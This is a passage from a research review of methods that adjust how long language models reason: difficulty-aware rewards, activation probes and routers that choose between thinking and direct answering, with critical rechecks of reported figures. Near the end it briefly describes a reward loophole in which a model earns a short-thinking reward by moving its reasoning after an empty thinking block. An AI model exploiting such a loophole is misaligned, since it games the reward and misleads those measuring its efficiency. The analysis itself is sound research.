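and a wrong answer gets nothing. Here $\ell$ runs from 0 for a relatively short attempt to 1 for a relatively long one. The weight $w_{\text{easy}}$ rises from 0 at $s = 0.75$ to 1 at $s = 1$, and $w_{\text{hard}}$ rises from 0 at $s = 0.25$ to 1 at $s = 0$. If the model solves a question in 15 of 16 attempts, $w_{\text{easy}}$ is 0.75, and a right answer of average length ($\ell = 0.5$) earns 0.925. If it solves the question twice, $w_{\text{hard}}$ is 0.5 and the same answer earns 1.05.

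Averaged over eight tests, CODA used 15% to 21% fewer tokens than training on right answers alone, and its accuracy was 0.1 to 0.5 points higher. Nearly all of the reduction in tokens came from easier questions. The model has no access to $s$ at test time, so it must either tell easy questions from hard ones itself or stop sooner once it has an answer, and we can't tell which from the token counts.

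*Think How to Think* uses a more explicit method, TH2T, which trains R1-distilled models to begin with a remark about the problem's difficulty. In the training data, easy problems have short solutions that begin "This is a simple question, let's think quickly", and hard problems have long solutions that begin with a remark that the problem is hard. A second stage cuts training solutions off where the reasoning becomes redundant or starts to loop, and adds a cue to move on. The table shows average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in brackets. It includes versions that leave out one kind of cue.

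| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,057 (91.5%) | 2,857 (85.2%) | 10,570 (50.0%) |
| No difficulty remark | 503 (90.8%) | 1,906 (85.2%) | 8,213 (50.0%) |
| No redundancy cue | 397 (92.0%) | 2,265 (86.0%) | 8,684 (46.7%) |
| Both | 275 (92.9%) | 1,772 (86.8%) | 7,490 (50.0%) |

TH2T cut tokens by 74% on GSM8K and 38% on MATH. The difficulty remark mattered more on GSM8K, and the redundancy cue mattered more on MATH, so much of the excess on harder problems seems to come from failing to stop. Better difficulty estimates would not fix looping, which ended 59.5% of the wrong answers on MATH before training and 21.4% after.

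The method also improved the model's stated judgements of difficulty. The model labelled 14.9% of GSM8K problems correctly before training and 98.3% afterwards. The first figure is low partly because the model usually answered "medium" when it could, while the test counted every problem as easy or hard. Training taught the model to write these labels, so the improvement doesn't show that its internal estimate changed. The model did also label problems accurately on Omni-MATH, which wasn't in the training data, getting 96.7% right on the easy levels and 93.3% on the hard ones.

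The check on the model's internal state in *Think How to Think* is weak. The paper treats confidence in the first output token as a sign of how difficult the model perceives a problem to be, and reports that this confidence rose after training. But training had taught the model to begin every response with the same marker, which would raise that confidence whatever the model had learned about difficulty. The trained model was also more confident on the hard Omni-MATH problems (17.76) than on the easy ones (17.05), the reverse of what was expected.

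He and colleagues' method, CARE, adjusts thinking length without estimating difficulty. It sorts 16 attempts at a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It rewards length if the longer half was more accurate, penalizes it if the shorter half was, and ignores it if they tied. Across four mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B trained with CARE reached 57.4% accuracy with 6,907 tokens on average. Training on right answers alone gave 54.8% with 7,767 tokens, and ALP, a method that sets its length penalty by difficulty, gave 54.9% with 7,389. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CARE's lead over ALP shrank to 0.8 points.

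CARE's results also suggest that length rarely matters. He and colleagues recomputed the preferred direction for Qwen3-1.7B from only 4 of the 16 attempts. The result agreed with the original on 87% of all questions, but on only 51% of those where the original favoured shorter or longer attempts. At least 73% of the questions must therefore have shown no preference in the original.

The main experiments in CODA, TH2T and CARE don't use probes to check whether the difficulty signal in the activations changed. CODA's "internal signal" is the success rate of sampled answers. Fitting a probe to predict each model's own success rate from its prompt activations, before and after training, could help separate the explanations. If thinking got shorter on easy problems but the probe predicted difficulty no better, the estimate was probably not the main obstacle, and training had probably changed how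 the model used it or when it stopped. If the probe improved by a similar amount in every model that learned to save tokens, but not in models trained on right answers alone, wrong estimates would be a more plausible cause of overthinking.

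## Can prompt activations decide when a model should think?

Many recent models can either write a chain of thought before answering or answer directly. Routing means choosing between these modes for each question. A router that reads prompt activations could choose before the model has written anything. The choice should depend on how much thinking would help, rather than on how difficult the question is.

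### The benefit of thinking

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p_0$ when it answers directly and $p_1$ when it thinks first, writing $t_0$ and $t_1$ tokens on average. If a right answer is worth $v$ tokens to the user, the expected value of a mode is $vp - t$. Thinking pays when

$$v\,(p_1 - p_0) > t_1 - t_0$$

Here are three invented questions, with a right answer worth 50,000 tokens.

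| Question | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Value of the gain | Extra tokens | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 500 | 1,000 | Direct |
| Middling | 0.45 | 0.80 | 17,500 | 7,000 | Thinking |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.02 | 0.03 | 500 | 15,000 | Direct |

The chance of failing without thinking is 0.03 on the easy question, 0.55 on the medium one and 0.98 on the nearly hopeless one. Any difficulty cut-off that makes the model think about the medium question also makes it think about the nearly hopeless one. This mistake wastes the most computation, because models usually think longest about the questions they fail. The example fits the finding of He, Zhou and colleagues that thinking length affects accuracy mainly on partially solvable questions.

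*CounterRoute* (2026) states almost the same rule. It chooses thinking only if the expected reward is higher than without thinking by more than a fixed margin $b$. The paper notes that $b$ expresses a preference for the mode that uses less compute and doesn't measure tokens. A fixed margin can therefore lead to the wrong choice when thinking is unusually long. With $b = 0.05$, the rule would choose thinking for a question with a gain of 0.10 and 15,000 extra tokens, although the gain justifies only 5,000.

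A router needs $p_0$ and $p_1$, or at least their difference. It may be harder to estimate $p_1$, since Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found that their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success less well at high effort than at low effort.

### Two routers that read activations

*Self-Route* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) predicts only $p_0$. It prompts an ordinary model for a very brief plan, with no calculations and no answer, and takes the activations at the plan's last token. A linear classifier uses these to predict whether the ordinary model would solve the question. If the predicted chance is high enough, that model answers, and otherwise a reasoning model does. The activations reflect 67 to 172 tokens of planning as well as the prompt, and the study doesn't compare the router with a classifier that uses activations from the prompt alone.

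The researchers built a training set of questions that covers every level of difficulty, measured by how often the ordinary model fails. They tested pairs of open models from 2024 and 2025, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, AIME 2024, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles.

| Models | Accuracy, always thinking | Accuracy, Self-Route | Tokens saved, as reported | Tokens saved, counting each test equally |
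|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.3% | 72.7% | 30% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 31% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, both modes | 84.5% | 82.6% | 54% | 23% |

The last two columns differ because the study averages accuracy equally over the five tests but weights tokens by the number of questions. AIME 2024, with 30 problems, therefore counts for a fifth of the average accuracy but hardly affects the average token count. The reported token counts also seem to exclude the plan. On GSM8K, the 7B pair averaged 324 tokens with Self-Route, only 16 more than the ordinary model alone, although the plan takes 67 tokens.

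With the 7B pair, accuracy on MATH fell from 95.0% to 87.8%. Gains on ARC-Challenge, where the ordinary model beat the reasoning model, nearly offset this drop, so the average loss was small.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, predict how likely a model is to answer correctly with and without thinking. They get direct answers from R1-distilled models by placing an empty thinking block after the question. For each training problem, they sample eight answers in each mode and record the share that are correct. A small network, with 3 to 7 million parameters, learns to predict both shares from the reasoning model's representation of the question. The model thinks if the predicted gain in accuracy from thinking reaches a threshold, which they set between 0.03 and 0.05 depending on the model.

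Small errors in the two predictions can add up in their difference. If one is 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low, the predicted gain is off by 0.10, which is more than the threshold, whereas equal errors in the same direction cancel. Liang and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for errors in the difference, which raised their score for the trade-off between accuracy and compute from 167 to 199. Doubling the penalty's weight eliminated the improvement.

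The labels are noisy too. With eight answers per mode and a success rate near one half, the measured gain has a standard error of about 0.25. The network can learn gains of a few hundredths only by averaging over many similar problems, so its predictions probably depend heavily on the kind of problem.

### Comparing routers with a coin toss

A router can save tokens without knowing anything about the questions. If it sends a random share $f$ of them to thinking, accuracy and tokens both lie on a straight line between the two modes:

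$$\text{accuracy} = a_0 + f(a_1 - a_0), \qquad \text{tokens} = t_0 + f(t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of a mode over all questions. In the ThinkSwitcher study, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 46.0% accuracy with 1,079 tokens when answering directly and 64.6% with 7,617 tokens when thinking. ThinkSwitcher reached 62.8% with 5,405 tokens. Choosing modes at random would use the same number of tokens at $f = 0.66$ and reach 58.3%.

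The table shows this calculation for both studies. It includes a router that Liang and colleagues trained on the same problems using ModernBERT, a small language model whose only input is the question's text.

| Router, test and model | Accuracy | Random choice with the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkSwitcher, seven mathematics tests, 1.5B | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| ThinkSwitcher, same tests, 7B | 62.8% | 58.3% |
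| ThinkSwitcher, same tests, 14B | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Text-only router, same tests, 1.5B | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| Text-only router, same tests, 7B | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Text-only router, same tests, 14B | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| Self-Route, MATH, 7B pair | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Self-Route, MATH, 32B pair | 93.6% | 89.8% |
| Self-Route, MATH, Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.2% |

ThinkSwitcher beats random choice by about 4 points for every model, while the text-only router barely beats random choice for the two larger models. For those two, the text-only router sent every AIME 2025 problem to thinking, and for the 7B model it sent nearly every GSM8K problem to direct answers, so it seems to have mostly recognized which benchmark a problem came from. The comparison favours reading activations, but the routers also had different training targets. The text-only router was trained to predict which mode would do better,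 and ThinkSwitcher was trained to predict each mode's success rate.

Self-Route's advantage on MATH ranges from nothing to about 4 points. The 7B pair's result there is what a coin toss would give.

What a router predicts also affects how many tokens it saves. On AIME 2024, Self-Route saved only 2% of tokens with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because the ordinary model fails most of these problems and the router sends them to thinking. ThinkSwitcher cut the same model's tokens by 27% on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 51.7% to 48.3%, and by 38% on AIME 2025, where it fell from 39.2% to 37.5%. To save that much, it almost certainly often skipped thinking on problems the model would have failed even with thinking. The accuracy figures are rough because each competition has so few problems, and the prompts and setups differ between the studies.

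### A router that uses only the prompt

The cleanest test of prompt activations comes from *Pre-Decisional Reasoning Budgets for Referring Audio-Visual Segmentation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different kind of task. The model is given a sentence describing an object in a video, such as the instrument that plays the longest, and has to outline that object. It can reason about the sentence first and then pass a more precise phrase to the software that draws the outline.

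The researchers ran every sample with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning, then labelled each one with the shortest option whose score came within 0.02 of the best. The label therefore reflects how much reasoning helped. On the main test split, 42.4% of the labelled samples needed no reasoning and 30.3% needed long reasoning. Always using the labelled option would have scored 5.3 to 7.4 points higher than always using long reasoning, because long reasoning sometimes added wrong details to the phrase.

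A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether a sample needed any reasoning with 70.1% accuracy, clearly better than predictors that used only the text or the model's uncertainty. Always answering "yes" would be right for about 58% of the main split. A small network reading the same activations then chose among the three options. Compared with always reasoning at length, it used 60% fewer reasoning tokens and kept about 96% of the quality. The activations therefore contain a real but weak signal, since perfect choices would have improved quality and the network's choices lowered it slightly.

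The labelling left out samples on which all three options failed, although the final evaluation included them. These samples correspond to the nearly hopeless questions in the invented example. The rule would have correctly labelled them "no reasoning", but only because it breaks ties in favour of the option with the least reasoning.

For text, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues report that routing with their success probes matched high-compute accuracy at 70% lower cost, but that in some cases the probes were too unreliable for routing to work well.

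### Skipping after five thinking tokens

Xu and colleagues used their Tele-Lens probes, which predict the final answer from the activations, to decide when to skip thinking. They let the model write the first five tokens of its chain of thought and calculate how widely the probe spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i}{\log C}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $C = 20$ is the number of answer tokens across all tasks. $\bar{H}$ is 0 if the probe assigns all probability to one answer and 1 if it assigns every answer the same probability. If $\bar{H}$ falls below a threshold at any of the first positions, the method stops the chain and has the model answer directly.

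The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on the 12 tasks. CSQA is a set of common-sense questions.

| Threshold | Skipped, average | Skipped, CSQA | Skipped, MMLU | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.1% | 6.8% | 5.0% | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 16.2% | 12.4% | −0.03 |
| 0.2 | 6.2% | 28.8% | 20.2% | −0.37 |

At every threshold, the method never skipped thinking on the arithmetic, mathematics and puzzle tasks, where thinking helps the model most. Xu and colleagues report skipping up to 16.2% with an accuracy loss of 0.03 points, but the 16.2% is for CSQA alone and the loss is the average over all 12 tasks.

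Skipping thinking saves less text than these percentages suggest, because the model's chains are short on the skipped questions. Even if those questions had chains of average length for their task, a threshold of 0.1 would cut the total thinking text by less than 1%. The method could also skip thinking on more CSQA questions, since Qwen3-32B gets 77.6% right without thinking and 82.3% with it.

A confident early guess suggests that $p_0$ is high, but the probe can't identify questions that the model would get wrong even after thinking. It would be uncertain on those questions, so the model would think without benefit. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so Xu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

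### Asking or sampling the model instead

Some routers don't need activations. *DART* (2026) samples several direct answers and, if they agree, accepts that answer. If they disagree, the model thinks, with a larger token budget when the answers are more varied. This needs no training, but it estimates something closer to difficulty than to the benefit of thinking. If a question is too hard for the model even with thinking, the direct answers will often disagree, so the model thinks anyway. And when the direct answers all make the same mistake, DART accepts it without thinking.

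*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches on six open models from 2025 and 2026, using mathematics, science and programming tests. It includes Self-Route and ThinkSwitcher in its classification of methods but doesn't test either, so its results show how well routers do without reading activations. They are a useful baseline for routers that do read them.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five tests. The accuracies are calculated from the scores on the individual tests because the paper's averages are all 10 points too low, though this doesn't affect the ranking.

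| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 50.9% | 16,400 |
| Never think | 52.4% | 5,500 |
| Prompt telling the model to match its thinking to the difficulty | 57.6% | 12,400 |
| Model rates the difficulty in a separate call, then answers | 54.0% | 14,300 |
| The same router after reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 5,000 |
| AdaptThink, a 2025 method that trains the model to choose | 55.0% | 12,900 |
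| Direct answer, redone with thinking if the model was uncertain | 55.8% | 21,200 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that routing preserves accuracy and saves a moderate number of tokens. That is easy to achieve with this model, because it is more accurate on average when it never thinks than when it always does. Thinking lowered its accuracy on both programming tests, possibly because many chains reached the 32,768-token limit.

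Two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, are a harder test because they do much better with thinking. When they rated the difficulty in a separate call, routing cut tokens by about half but lowered accuracy by 7 and 12 points, respectively. Choosing at random with the same number of tokens would have been 0.4 to 0.5 points more accurate for both models. This agrees with the earlier finding that language models are poor at rating how hard a problem is.

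Prompts that told the same two models to adjust their effort as they answered worked much better, beating random choice by about 6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 5 for Seed-OSS-36B. Both methods leave the judgement to the model, but these prompts don't force it to commit to a rating before it starts. They may also improve the thinking itself, so the advantage may not come from better decisions about when to think.

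### Training the model to choose

A model can also learn to choose whether to think as part of its response. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), the first word of the response is NoThink, Short or Long. Training rewards the model according to this choice and caps the number of tokens in the two shorter modes. In *When2Think* (2026), the model either continues inside the thinking block or closes it immediately and answers.

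If a model's first token determines whether it thinks, its prompt activations make that decision, because they set the token's probabilities. But this doesn't tell us what information the decision uses. A model could pass most tests by recognizing competition mathematics, without estimating difficulty.

Training also needs questions that differ in how much they benefit from thinking. An early version of *Learning When to Think* had only a short and a long mode and used Countdown, a number puzzle. The model ended up always choosing the same mode, because the puzzles were about equally difficult and neither mode was more accurate.

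A router can also be trained without changing the answering model. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router by Guo and others that learns to predict the gain from thinking by comparing performance and token use with and without it, and uses thinking only when the predicted gain is large enough. In HRBench, training only the router with reinforcement learning cut token use by 65% compared with the untrained version, with about the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, the trained router used 7,100 tokens, fewer than either fixed mode, so much of the saving there probably came from a third option, thinking under a token limit.

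Commercial systems also adjust thinking automatically. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's documentation on Claude's adaptive thinking, and describe both as systems that send requests to models of different sizes or vary the reasoning effort. They say these mechanisms fundamentally depend on how well a model can sense the input's complexity through internal planning, but that doesn't follow from the description. A separate classifier that reads only the request's text, like the ModernBERT router, could do the same job, and we would learn nothing from it about the answering model's activations.

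### New kinds of question

A router trained on particular questions may route others poorly. He, Ding and colleagues showed this by training a second version of Self-Route only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Models | Trained on all difficulty levels | Trained on GSM8K only | Random choice with the same tokens as the GSM8K version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B pair | 56.7% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
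| 32B pair | 73.3% | 53.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The router trained on school arithmetic sent many competition problems to the ordinary model or the direct mode, and its choices among them were no better than random. On GSM8K itself, the two versions were almost equally accurate, so testing only on familiar questions would not have revealed the problem.

HRBench's training data are all mathematics, where thinking helps Qwen3.5-9B, but this model does better on the programming tests without thinking. The router trained by reinforcement learning scored 30.5% and 29.4% on the two programming tests, compared with 35.9% and 32.8% for never thinking, and used more tokens. It apparently applied a rule from mathematics that was wrong for code.

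ThinkSwitcher's results are all in mathematics, and Liang and colleagues say they haven't tested it on tasks such as writing code. Hu, Chen and colleagues tested their router on a second benchmark without retraining it and found a similar trade-off between compute and quality. That benchmark rewrites the descriptions but reuses videos from the original collection, so it mainly tests the router on new wording.

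### Direct answers that still contain reasoning

In most of these studies, "direct" only means that the thinking block is empty. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) defines the non-thinking mode this way. In *When2Think*, the model writes the rest of its response freely after the empty block, so it can still reason there, and the direct mode may use more compute than the routing rule assumes.

Models often reason step by step even when thinking is turned off. Liang and colleagues give an example in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finds the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With an empty thinking block, it still works through numbered steps and reaches the right answer in 1,085 tokens, compared with 7,591 when it thinks. In its non-thinking mode, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME 2025 problems in HRBench, over half of the 23,100 it used with thinking. GPT-OSS-20B at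 its lowest effort averaged about 800 tokens across the HRBench tests, so the modes meant to produce direct answers aren't comparable between models.

On AIME 2025, Qwen3.5-9B solved 16 of 30 problems without thinking and 21 with it. The model still reasons with thinking off, so the five extra problems show the benefit of about 10,000 more tokens. A router that uses a probe to predict this benefit may therefore be deciding whether a medium-length solution is enough.

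Leakage can also make savings look larger than they are if a study counts only thinking tokens, because the model may have moved its reasoning into the answer. HRBench and ThinkSwitcher avoid this by counting all output tokens, though HRBench still classifies a response as non-thinking if its thinking block has fewer than 10 tokens, regardless of the answer's length.

The same loophole could affect training. If a reward favours an empty thinking block but ignores the length of the answer, a model can earn it by reasoning after the block. *Learning When to Think* makes this harder by capping the tokens that the model can generate in its shorter modes. To measure $p_0$ without written reasoning, researchers would have to make the model give only its final answer. On competition problems, that would probably lower $p_0$ and increase the measured benefit of thinking, so a router trained on the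 new labels would choose thinking more often.
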